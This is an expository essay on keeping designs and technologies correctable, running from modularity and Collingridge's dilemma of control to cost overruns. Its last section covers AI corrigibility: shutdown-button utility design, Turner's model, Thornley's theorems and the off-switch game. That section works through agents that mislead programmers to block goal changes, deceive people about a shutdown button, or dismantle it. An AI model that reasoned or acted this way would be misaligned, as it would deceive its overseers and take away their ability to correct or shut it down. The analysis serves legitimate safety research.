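Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark applied option value to design in *Design Rules* (2000). When engineers try a new version of something, they can keep the old version if the new one turns out worse. Each attempt is therefore an option, and its value grows with the uncertainty about the result. Suppose a new version's performance differs from the old one's by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average new version is no better than the old one, but the engineers use a new version only when it is better, so on average they gain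 about 0.4σ.

Suppose a machine has nine parts, and a redesign changes the value of each by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 10. The change in the whole machine's value has a standard deviation of 30. If the machine is integral, the engineers have to accept or reject all nine new parts together, and their expected gain is about 12. If it is modular, they can keep the good new parts and reject the bad ones, so their expected gain is about 4 on each part, or 36 in total. In general, dividing a design into *n* equal and independent modules multiplies the value of redesigning it by √*n*.

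In this example, the engineers should pay up to 24 to make the machine modular. They may need to spend some of that on defining the boundaries between the nine parts and testing each part separately. The gain also shrinks if the new parts tend to succeed or fail together, because being able to choose among them is worth nothing when all nine are good or all nine are bad.

Modules also let engineers concentrate their effort on the parts where it gains the most. A second independent attempt at a part adds about 0.28σ to the expected gain, where σ is the part's standard deviation. If an attempt costs 3, a second one is worthwhile for a part with a standard deviation of 20, where it adds 5.6, but not for a part with a standard deviation of 10, where it adds 2.8. In an integral machine, a second attempt means redesigning the whole machine again.

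A firm faces a similar choice when it decides whether to build in stages. In Kort, Murto and Pawlina (2005), the firm can save money by completing a project in one go, or complete it in parts and choose the best time for each part.

All this depends on whether engineers can tell which version of a part is better, just as the rule for corrections depends on noticing errors. Changing one part must also have few effects on the others, or the options aren't really separate.

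### When it pays to be hard to change

In the cases so far, the ability to correct a solution at worst went unused, but people sometimes do better when a solution is hard to change.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a house that is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $15,000 to anyone else. The seller might hold out for a price close to $20,000. But suppose the buyer makes a binding bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows this, the most he can get from the buyer is $16,000. The buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more, and the bet would not help him if he could quietly cancel it.

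A commitment can also help both sides. Suppose a government wants firms to build factories but can easily change the taxes they pay. In the investment model in Stokey's *Wait-and-See* (2013), firms stop investing while they are uncertain about a coming tax change, then carry out the postponed projects in a temporary boom. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) explains that firms are especially sensitive to risk because they can't get most of their investment back and can usually postpone it. The government keeps its options open by leaving tax law easy to change, but firms may respond by keeping theirs open too and not building.

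When a solution is easier to correct, it is also easier to change by mistake when it was right. Suppose *p* is 0.25 and *d* is 0.8, so that by the earlier rule the correctable solution saves 10 but loses 5 in performance. Suppose also that in the 75% of cases with no error, people think they see one a tenth of the time. They then change the correctable solution and lose 80, but leave the optimised one alone because it is too hard to change. The average loss from these mistakes is 6, which turns a net gain of 5 into a net loss of 1.

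A correctable solution also makes it easier to undo a mistaken change. If people notice their mistake quickly, and it costs them 20 instead of 80, the correctable solution is better by 3.5. Software companies can often catch a mistake this early by trying a change on a few users first. People should be more careful about changing a solution when they won't see the damage until much later, or when their judgement is no better than that of the people who designed it. In the off-switch game, a model of whether an AI system should let a person shut it down, the answer depends partly on how likely the person is to be right.

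Tampering is a different problem, because the person making the change intends the harm. If a manufacturer can repair a million door locks overnight by sending them new software, an attacker who gains control of the update system can open a million doors. A 1% chance of an attack that does 500 units of harm is an expected harm of 5 units, as much as the whole performance loss in the earlier example. Putting the lock's program in permanent memory prevents the attack but also the repair. It is usually better to make harmful changes harder without making useful ones much harder. For example, the lock can refuse software that doesn't carry the manufacturer's digital signature. The risk then moves to the signing key, which the manufacturer has to protect.

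Finally, some solutions don't last long enough to justify the effort of making them correctable. Suppose programmers spend 5 days making a program modular, and this saves 50 days whenever someone notices an error that needs a major correction. If the chance of that is 2% a year, they save one day a year on average and break even after five years. They should skip the work for a program that will run only once, though people misjudge how long things will last. The lifetime matters here because the programmers spend the 5 days only once. If a correctable solution instead loses some performance every year, as a slower timetable does, both the loss and the expected saving grow with its lifetime.

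### Errors that nobody has named

The rule requires estimates of *p*, *d* and the correction costs, and small differences in them can change the answer. In the first example, the optimised solution is better if *p* · *d* is 0.08 and the correctable one is better if it is 0.12. Few people can estimate the chance of a design error that precisely. It is often easier to work out the break-even chance and then ask whether the real chance is clearly higher or lower. For example, if a modular design costs 1 and would save 1,000, it is worth having at any chance above 0.1%.

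This works for kinds of error that people can describe. A railway can count how often trains run late and estimate how often a bridge closes. It can't estimate how often a fault that nobody has thought of will occur, or what correcting it would cost. Krishna (1992) argues in *Conceptually Based Measures of Structural Adaptability* that flexibility can in general be defined only relative to the changes that occur. Ulrich's modular trailer is easy to adapt for a heavier load, but that is little evidence of how easily an engineer could adapt it to a law that bans its tyres.

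People sometimes add an entry for "other errors" and guess its probability from similar past projects. That gives them a value for *p*, but they still have to guess whether the correctable design would make those errors any cheaper to fix. Sutton's *Flexibility, Profitability and Survival in an (Objective) Model of Knightian Uncertainty* uses a model that doesn't rest on subjective probabilities to study how firms' investment in their capabilities affects their survival. Collingridge also wanted a way to choose technologies without putting a probability on every fault.

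## Choosing technologies when their faults cannot be foreseen

In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have told it what to change, because air pollution and the harm from leaded petrol were still to come. Today the harms are well known, but removing them means altering millions of vehicles, the fuel industry, and towns laid out around driving. Collingridge used this example to illustrate what he called the *dilemma of control*. When a technology is new, people can change it but don't know enough about its harms to avoid them. By the time they do, as Genus and Stirling quote him, "control has become costly and slow".

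Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to predict harms earlier. According to Croy, Collingridge thought these attempts were doomed, so he looked for ways to keep technologies changeable after people start to use them.

The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, suggests considering what people know separately from what they can control. It reports that risks have been harder to manage when they depend heavily on how the public and politicians respond to an innovation, or when the technology is a broad capability without clear limits.

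### How entrenchment grows

A technology becomes more entrenched as people adjust other things to it, and some of those people gain an interest in keeping it. An oil company, a mechanic and a commuter would each lose something if cars changed, so any of them may oppose the change.

Entrenchment can begin before anyone knows which version of a technology is best. The US Navy's first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, used a light-water reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water. Athenarium's *Bandwagon jumping* recounts the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that this gave the design an early advantage. When power companies began to order reactors, most buyers and sellers were already prepared for light water, while nobody had built a full-scale version of one rival, the high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Each company had good reason to choose the familiar design, and each order made it more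 familiar to the next buyer.

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt developed a general account of this process, which he called *generative entrenchment*. A feature of an organism is entrenched to the extent that other features depend on it during development. A mutation that alters an early step in an embryo's growth usually disturbs everything that builds on that step, so early steps tend to evolve very slowly. Wimsatt applied the same reasoning to scientific theories and to culture.

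The chance of changing a part without doing damage falls quickly as more things depend on it. Suppose each dependent has a 90% chance of surviving a change to the part, independently of the others. The change then does no damage 90% of the time with one dependent, 35% with ten, and 0.5% with fifty.

But the number of dependents matters less if they rely on only one aspect of the part. In Parnas's indexing program, for example, only the way other modules retrieve a character becomes entrenched, no matter how many modules use it. Designers can sometimes choose which aspect of a successful technology people depend on, even though they can't stop people from depending on it.

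### Deciding under ignorance

Someone who decides under *ignorance* can't list the possible results, let alone their probabilities. Expert planners are often in this position without realising it. New Energy World describes a comparison of more than 80 British energy scenarios, written between 2002 and 2009, with what happened later. In most of them, coal plants would be capturing their carbon emissions on a large scale by 2022, which didn't happen. Energy demand fell to a level that only one scenario had treated as plausible. Roy and Zeckhauser advise decision-makers to begin by taking steps to recognise when they might be ignorant, which is harder for a planner who has 80 scenarios to consult.

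Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that nobody can prove in advance that a decision is right. He concluded that people should compare options by what would happen if each turned out to be a mistake. They should, he thought, prefer the option whose mistakes they would find soon and fix cheaply, and keep looking for mistakes after choosing.

He used several criteria, which are easiest to tell apart with an example. Suppose a town expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new generating capacity. It can build one large station in ten years for £1,000 million, or add 50-megawatt units that take two years and cost £60 million each, which is 20% more per megawatt.

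Collingridge uses *corrigibility* to describe decisions. The decision to build small units is more corrigible, because the town can learn from the first unit after two years.

*Controllability* is how quickly and cheaply people can redirect the resulting system, which they may want to do even if nothing has broken, for example because voters no longer accept coal. *Flexibility* is the range of options that remain open. After building five small units, the town can still buy a different kind for the sixth.

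If the town can't estimate in advance what a correction would cost, Collingridge's advice is to choose the option with the lower fixed costs, because abandoning it would waste less money.

*Insensitivity to error* means that people can find and fix a mistake quickly, and end up nearly as well off as if they had chosen correctly. If demand grows to only 600 megawatts, the town can stop after 12 small units and spend £720 million, whereas the large station still costs £1,000 million. If demand reaches 1,000 megawatts, the small units cost £1,200 million. Wrongly choosing the large station therefore wastes £280 million, compared with £200 million for the small units.

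Collingridge regarded corrigible decisions, controllable systems and open options as three descriptions of the same aim, but these criteria can conflict. When errors make little difference to a system, its operators have less reason to look for them, as with the loose timetable that hid a track fault. Croy adds that every decision closes some options and opens others, so keeping options open is useful only if people can tell which ones they are likely to want.

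Collingridge also worried that errors would go unnoticed if experts were committed to a technology or if a few experts dominated their field. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with scientists arguing for particular policies. But he objected to rules that gave one side most of the funding or kept important facts secret.

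### The hedging circle

Electricity planners usually fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast demand generously and build enough large stations to meet it. By the time the stations open, most of the money has been spent, so the supplier gains by selling as much power as it can. Customers install electric heaters because power is plentiful, and demand rises towards the forecast. The planners conclude that they were right and forecast more growth. Collingridge called this the *hedging circle*.

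The circle makes large stations look safer than they are. Planners consider the harm from failing to meet the forecast, but not that demand might have stayed lower if they had built less. Small generators and better insulation therefore look risky.

Judging by the later British figures, planners can overestimate demand for years without consumption rising to match their forecasts. Demand fell partly because homes, industry and services became more efficient. This shows that the hedging circle can break, though it doesn't disprove Collingridge's account of it in an earlier period.

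Collingridge identified four signs that a technology will be inflexible, including a long lead time, large unit size and dependence on special infrastructure. When the lead time is long, people learn nothing from using the technology until it is finished, and conditions may change in the meantime. Large unit size leaves few units to learn from and makes each mistake bigger. Special infrastructure may lose its value if people abandon the technology.

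The fourth sign is capital intensity, meaning that most of the cost comes before the technology produces anything. Suppose two power stations each cost 100 over their lifetimes. One costs 90 to build and 10 to run, and the other costs 30 to build and 70 to run. If a town finds on opening day that it doesn't need its station, closing it saves 10 in the first case and 70 in the second.

Nuclear power has all four signs. Energy Skeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* explains that nobody can build a nuclear plant quickly, run it for a while and then change the design, because that would be too expensive and dangerous. Most organisations that build plants have not built many, so they rely on plans instead of experience. Clarke and Perrow studied the Shoreham plant on Long Island. Its owner finished it in the 1980s but never ran it commercially, after the county refused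 to take part in evacuation planning. They argue that organisations use such plans to justify complex systems to themselves and others, even when the plans rest on little or no experience.

### Britain's system-built tower blocks

System-built high-rise housing was another of Collingridge's cases. After the Second World War, British councils had to replace slums and bombed houses quickly. From 1956, central government paid them a larger subsidy per flat for taller blocks. In the 1960s it also encouraged councils to use building systems, in which crews assembled factory-cast concrete wall and floor panels on site. At the peak in 1966, about a quarter of the new council homes the government approved were in blocks of five or more storeys.

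One of these was Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of 110 flats in east London. Like many system-built blocks, it had no separate frame. The wall panels both enclosed the rooms and held up the panels above, which Ulrich calls function sharing. In May 1968, two months after the first tenants moved in, a woman on the 18th floor lit her stove and ignited leaking gas. The explosion blew out the walls at one corner. The floors above lost their support and fell, and their weight brought down the corner below, killing four people.

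The building rules of the time did not require designers to prevent one failure from spreading in this way, and councils had already put up many blocks of similar construction. The councils had to inspect these blocks, strengthen the joints and in many cases remove the gas supply. Engineers repaired Ronan Point, and people lived there again until the 1980s. When workers took it apart in 1986, they found that the original builders had made many of the joints badly.

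Three of Collingridge's signs clearly apply. Each block was a large unit, councils paid for it before anyone could live in it, and the factories needed big orders to cover their costs. Because of these orders, councils copied the design many times before they knew how the first blocks would perform. A bad joint in an ordinary house endangers one household, and a council can repair or demolish that house alone. In a tower block, repairing one wall affects the flats above it, and closing the building means finding homes for more than a hundred households.

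Copying a design can also help people correct it, if they learn from the early copies before making the rest. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes a programme to build 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal from three basic designs. Builders covered 19 districts in the first year and applied what they learned to later districts, until they had covered all 75. Flyvbjerg, who planned the programme, credits its success to repetition and speed. Independent evaluations were also favourable, but they don't show how much of the success came from repetition.

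### Popper, Lindblom and Deutsch

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted two kinds of reformer. A utopian reformer rebuilds a whole society to a plan. If life gets worse, nobody can tell which of the many changes caused it, and the reformer has a strong motive to silence complaints. A *piecemeal* reformer changes one institution, such as health insurance, compares the results with what people expected, and adjusts it. This resembles Popper's account of science, in which researchers make progress by finding errors in their theories. Genus and Stirling draw the same parallel with Collingridge, who wanted people to keep looking for flaws in a technology for as long as they used it.

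Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion from studying how officials make policy. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argued that officials do better with small changes to the present situation than with comprehensive plans, and that the groups a policy affects should keep adjusting to one another. According to a summary by Smithson, quoted in *can we make good decisions under ignorance* (2011), Lindblom also doubted that people always know what they want before they choose. A comprehensive plan needs a fixed objective, but people who take small steps can change theirs as they learn.

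In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch developed Popper's view that people should ask how they can remove bad rulers and bad policies without violence, rather than who should rule. Deutsch judges institutions by how well they allow people to find and correct errors. He therefore prefers plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins, to proportional representation, which can keep a small party in one coalition after another even when most voters reject it. He also distrusts compromises, because when two parties adopt a policy that neither believed in, its failure gives neither of them a reason to change its mind.

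Lindblom's mutual adjustment produces many such compromises, and Collingridge wanted to go further by giving each interest group a veto. A veto can stop a council from ordering fifty tower blocks at once. But if each group can also veto changes to existing technologies, the builders can prevent faults in the towers from being corrected. Collingridge's aim seems to require that groups be able to veto large commitments but not corrections.

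### Objections and replies

Croy argues that Collingridge's advice relies on the kind of prediction Collingridge rules out. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and people can't decide how much to spend without some idea of how often mistakes will occur and how bad they will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew it would need monitoring. If people really knew nothing about the future, they would have no more reason to choose a correctable technology than any other.

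Collingridge replies that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. He is partly right. An engineer can tell before construction starts that one 1,000-megawatt station will be harder to replace than one of twenty small units. This ranks the options by flexibility, but doesn't show how much performance the town should give up for the more flexible one. Croy proposes developing several alternatives, including some correctable ones, and narrowing them down as predictions improve. He also points out that ignorance is rarely complete. People could foresee much more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908.

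Small units also lose economies of scale. In the town example, the large station is cheaper whenever demand is above 800 megawatts. In *Big Is Fragile*, Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2016) accept that such savings exist but argue that large projects are disproportionately exposed to unexpected events, which can cost more than the savings. The large station loses its advantage even at full demand if it goes more than 20% over its estimate while the small units stay on budget. Overruns of that size are common. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) found that, in a sample of 245 large dams, three in four went over budget and one in ten cost more than three times the estimate. But the average overrun was 11% in North America and 104% elsewhere, so size can't be the only cause.

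Other critics worry that small steps lead only to a local peak. Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that Lindblom's method works only if present policies are fairly satisfactory and both the problems and the available means stay much the same. Amitai Etzioni argued in 1967 that a series of small steps may have no overall direction. He proposed *mixed scanning*, in which people survey all the main alternatives roughly and then examine the promising ones in detail.

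Testing a very different design need not take a large commitment. A power company can try one generator of a completely new type while the rest of its network runs as before. If the trial succeeds, the company has found a way to improve the network without first making all of it worse. However, a small trial won't reveal some harms, such as smog, which nobody would have noticed in a city with only a hundred cars.

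Some goals also need a large step, such as building a bridge, which carries no traffic until it is finished. Others are urgent, and Croy thinks a less flexible approach can be equally or more reasonable when time is short, mentioning the race to the moon and the search for an AIDS treatment. Collingridge advised people to avoid decisions they can't take in small steps, but that is hard to do when the goal is important.

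Small steps can be fast, though. According to Flyvbjerg, Tesla began production in the first part of its Nevada battery factory in 2015 and opened the factory in 2016 with three of 21 planned blocks complete. It could therefore find faults in the early blocks before building the others. Genus and Stirling accept that many small changes can add up to a radical one, but still see a conflict between Collingridge's approach and the urgent, large-scale action that problems such as climate change call for.

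Finally, some critics read Collingridge as separating technology from society, as if a machine developed by itself and people then tried to control it. He replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Councils chose tower blocks partly because of the subsidy for height, which supports his point. But his reply doesn't answer Genus and Stirling's criticism that he wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, without explaining how to identify them in advance or give them influence against powerful firms and ministries.

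### Cost overruns by type of project

If Collingridge is right about the signs of inflexibility, mistakes should cost more in technologies that show them. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compared the final cost of 11,011 projects, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate when the decision to build was made. Below are eight of their 23 project types.

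| Type of project | Projects | Average cost ÷ estimate | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76% |

Nuclear plants and dams, which have all or most of Collingridge's signs, did badly, while solar and wind farms, which are made up of many small units, did well. Delays follow the same order. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) gives average schedule overruns of 65% for nuclear plants, 44% for dams, 22% for wind farms and 0% for solar farms. Its samples of nuclear and solar projects are almost the same size as those in the table, so the two sources probably share much of their data.

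Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the difference by modularity. They call solar power, electricity transmission, wind power and pipelines "modular natives" because people build them by repeating a basic unit. On average, these projects cost 12% more than estimated, and all the others cost 54% more. The researchers also fitted a curve to the largest overruns in each group. On this curve, the share of projects with a cost ratio above *x* falls in proportion to *x*^−α. For the modular group α was 2.63, so a cost ratio ten times as high is about 430 times rarer. For the others α was 0.97, which makes it only about nine times rarer. If α is 1 or less, the curve has no finite average, and past overruns are a poor guide to the next one.

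This is weaker evidence for modularity than it appears. There is no accepted way to measure how modular a project is, so the researchers ranked the types by average overrun and classed the best four as modular. They give a reason for classing each one that way, but because the four were chosen for their low overruns, they would have beaten the rest whatever they had in common. Roads, which the researchers left out of the modular group, had an average overrun of 15%, almost as low as the 14% for pipelines, which they included.

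IT projects don't fit Collingridge's signs either. Programmers can usually change software without rebuilding anything physical, yet IT projects overran by nearly as much as dams. They also make up about half of the non-modular group, so they strongly affect its average. Even small IT projects overran, and the largest overrun in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) was on a project budgeted at $1,500 that ended up costing $425,000, or 283 times as much. A dam that overran by the same ratio would ruin most builders, but a large company could absorb the loss on this IT project, so a ratio is a poor measure of the harm an error does.

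The main difficulty is that a cost overrun measures how wrong the estimate was, not how hard the result is to correct. A project can cost exactly what its planners expected and still be almost impossible to change afterwards. The system-built tower blocks consisted of repeated factory-made parts, and their joints would have been no easier to repair if the blocks had come in on budget. An overrun can even be a sign of correction. If users try an early version of a new program and ask for changes, the cost rises because the programmers are fixing mistakes that a dam builder would have had to leave in place.

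A better test would follow projects after they open and record how long people took to find each serious fault and what they spent fixing it. Learning rates come a little closer to such a test than overruns do. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the cost of solar panels falls by about 20% each time total production doubles, while nuclear plants have generally become more expensive as companies built more of them. Some of the fall for solar presumably comes from larger factories and cheaper materials, but manufacturers can also correct a fault in one batch before making the next. Owners of the faulty panels still have to replace them.

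## Why an agent that maximises a goal has reason to resist correction

Unlike a faulty solar panel, an agent might resist being changed. To work out when it would, researchers usually start with an ideal agent that maximises *expected utility*.

Such an agent gives every possible outcome a number, its *utility*. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Saying that the agent "prefers" or "wants" something means only that it acts as if it did.

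Suppose an agent dispatches trains, and its utility is the number of trains that arrive on time, usually 900 a day. Its programmers notice that it never holds a train for connecting passengers, so they plan to make it count punctual passengers instead. With the new goal, more passengers would arrive on time but only 800 trains would. The agent judges the change by its current goal, so it scores it as a loss of 100 on-time trains a day.

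If the programmers have a 50% chance of going ahead, the agent expects 850 punctual trains. Suppose it can cut that chance to 10% by sending them misleading reports, and the effort delays 20 trains. It then expects 890 − 20 = 870, so it sends the reports. It would accept up to 40 delayed trains, which is the reduction in probability (0.4) times the number of trains at stake (100).

Telling the agent that its programmers always meant it to count passengers doesn't help. As Soares and colleagues point out, the agent still judges the change by its current goal, and it now has a reason to make the programmers believe it already has the goal they intended.

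The agent has reason to resist a correction only if it would lower the agent's expected score, as measured by its present goal. Most changes to the goal itself would do so. But if the programmers offer it a better map of the track, which would make ten more trains punctual, it has reason to accept. It would even accept being shut down if its replacement would run more trains on time.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

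Soares and colleagues studied the crudest correction, a button that shuts the agent down. They wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if people press the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
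5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to use the normal utility function when nobody presses the button, and to reward the agent for shutting down when somebody does. The difficulty is choosing the reward, *c*. Suppose the normal goal is worth 100 and people have a 30% chance of pressing the button. By deceiving them, the agent can cut that chance to 10%, but it then achieves only 95 if it keeps running. Honesty is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3*c*, and deception is worth 0.9 × 95 + 0.1*c*. The agent therefore deceives people if *c* is below 77.5. If deception instead raises the chance to 60%, and the agent again achieves only 95 if it keeps running, it deceives them when *c* is above about 107.

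Soares and colleagues prove that manipulations of this kind always have such thresholds. Setting the reward too high may be more dangerous than setting it too low, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make people press it.

With a reward of 100, the agent gains nothing from either manipulation, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL models agents that learn what people want), notes that an agent might find a use for the button's parts that slightly increases its reward, and would then dismantle the button.

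Programmers could also add penalties for deception and for blocking the button. Soares and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They want an agent that has no incentive to look for them.

### A conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The AI researcher Alexander Turner examined whether a cleverer utility function could meet all the requirements, using a model small enough to check by hand. After ten steps, an agent ends up at A, B or C, and its reward depends only on that final position. At the start, it can disable correction and then go to any of the three. If it doesn't, people correct it, and it has to go to the place they have chosen.

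Turner calls the agent *weakly corrigible* if at least one of its best plans leaves correction on, and *strictly corrigible* if all of them do. Suppose people have chosen A and the three places have different rewards. If A has the highest reward, the agent would go there even without correction, so it has no reason to disable correction. If B or C has the highest reward, the agent disables correction so that it can go there instead.

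People want to be able to send the agent to any of the three places, A, B and C. The agent will accept being sent to A only if the reward there is at least as high as at B and C, and the same applies to the other two. All three rewards must therefore be equal. Such an agent accepts any correction but has no goal to pursue, because every plan is equally good.

The reward could instead depend on whether people have corrected the agent. Suppose A, B and C are worth 11, 12 and 13 after a correction, and 1, 2 and 3 without one. The agent now always leaves correction on. But if people would leave it alone unless it tricked them into correcting it, the same agent tricks them, because it gains at least 8 by doing so.

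To behave well in both situations, the agent would have to rank corrected outcomes above uncorrected ones in the first situation but not in the second. That conflicts with the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which concern preferences between *lotteries* (sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each). The agent must be able to rank any two lotteries (completeness), and if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it must prefer X to Z (transitivity). A small enough change in the probabilities must not reverse a strict preference (continuity), and neither must mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both options (independence). An agent that obeys these axioms acts as if it maximised the expected value of one fixed utility function of the final outcomes, and such a function cannot rank the same outcomes differently in the two situations.

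A corrigible agent could still be rational. Turner's agent cares only about where it ends up, but an agent could also care about how it got there, and lose utility whenever it disables correction or tricks someone. Its preferences between whole histories could obey all four axioms, although somebody would still have to define trickery. Turner regards such a penalty as a patch and sees more promise in rewards that depend on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

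The model also assumes that the agent can't influence which correction people choose. If it can, it may allow correction but steer people towards the change that best serves its current goal.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved results that also cover many agents that don't maximise expected utility. His First Theorem applies to an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. The agent will try to prevent them if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause them to press it if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

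The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has transitive preferences, and favours a higher chance of what it prefers. Its preference between two lotteries must not depend on what else is available, and it must be indifferent to shifts of probability between lotteries it values equally. It must also care about its attempts to manipulate the button only for their results.

An agent with no preference about the button would be safe, but the Second Theorem shows why a useful agent will rarely lack one. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run, it must prefer 3 in a long run to 3 in a short one. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. This means it can lack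 a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of short and long runs, so in at least 30 it has a reason to influence how long it runs.

Interfering with a shutdown button takes time and resources, which might be enough to discourage an agent. The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to interfere. Thornley's example is a fact-finding agent patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts in the second period to finding 50 in the first. It doesn't care whether it shuts down right after finding 50 facts or runs for another period and finds nothing more. It must then prefer finding nothing now and 101 facts later to finding 50 now and shutting down, so it will give up all 50 to stay on.

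A more patient agent will give up more facts now to get facts later. If an agent values a fact in the next period at half a fact now, it values the 101 facts at 50.5 and would give up 50 to get them. If it values a fact in the next period at nine-tenths of a fact now, it would give up 90. Developers could train an impatient agent, but it would be less useful for any task in which the early steps bring results only later.

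Thornley offers the theorems as a guide to which premises designers might drop. An agent that can't think a step ahead, or doesn't favour better chances of getting what it prefers, would be of little use. Dropping transitivity might leave a useful agent, but Thornley doesn't see how it would make the agent easier to shut down. Letting preferences depend on the available options has some promise, although Soares and colleagues found several problems with one version.

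Completeness is another assumption that could be dropped, as the title of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also proposes. Someone who can't choose between working as a nurse or a carpenter may still be unable to choose if the nursing job pays £10 more, whereas someone indifferent between the two would then choose nursing. An agent might similarly have no preference between any short run and any long one, while still preferring more facts in runs of the same length. The Second and Third Theorems would then no longer apply.

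The remaining candidate is the agent's indifference to manipulating the button. Thornley doubts that developers could rely on training an agent to dislike such manipulation. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, or its dislike might be too weak when a lot is at stake. Nobody can yet inspect a trained system well enough to rule out either possibility.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this premise fails more easily than Thornley suggests. Thorstad's dog, for example, likes to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when asked. The First Theorem concerns an agent's preferences when nobody has made a request, but a request to shut down is evidence that something may be going badly wrong. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also see a difference between ignoring a request and never receiving one. This is a good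 objection to applying the theorem to every agent, but it leaves open whether training can produce an agent that cares enough about such requests, which Thornley doubts.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the idea that a request carries information. It models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

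Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A perfect overseer would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for the overseer's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, much as the town gained by waiting to learn more before it built a dam.

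Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the overseer never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. At a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If the overseer makes the wrong choice 2% of the time, waiting is worth

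0.99 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.02 × 10 = 9.70,

so the robot stops deferring.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, perfect overseer | Waiting, overseer errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| 0.98 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.7 |

With these payoffs, if the action is good with probability *p* and the overseer errs with probability *e*, waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1). Waiting is therefore better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, only if the overseer errs less often than the robot would by acting.

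A robot is sometimes right to act without letting a human stop it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the robot decides whether to wait for approval using its own estimate of its reliability. If it thinks an action has a 99% chance of being good when the true figure is 90%, it acts at once, expecting a value of 9.8. The action is really worth 8, and waiting would have been worth 8.8.

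Even a robot with accurate estimates defers less as it learns more about what people want, unless its overseers improve too. Designers can't solve this by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Later work varied the assumptions. In Hadfield-Menell's model, a fallible overseer errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that a robot with a fallible overseer will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, and may not leave it alone even then.

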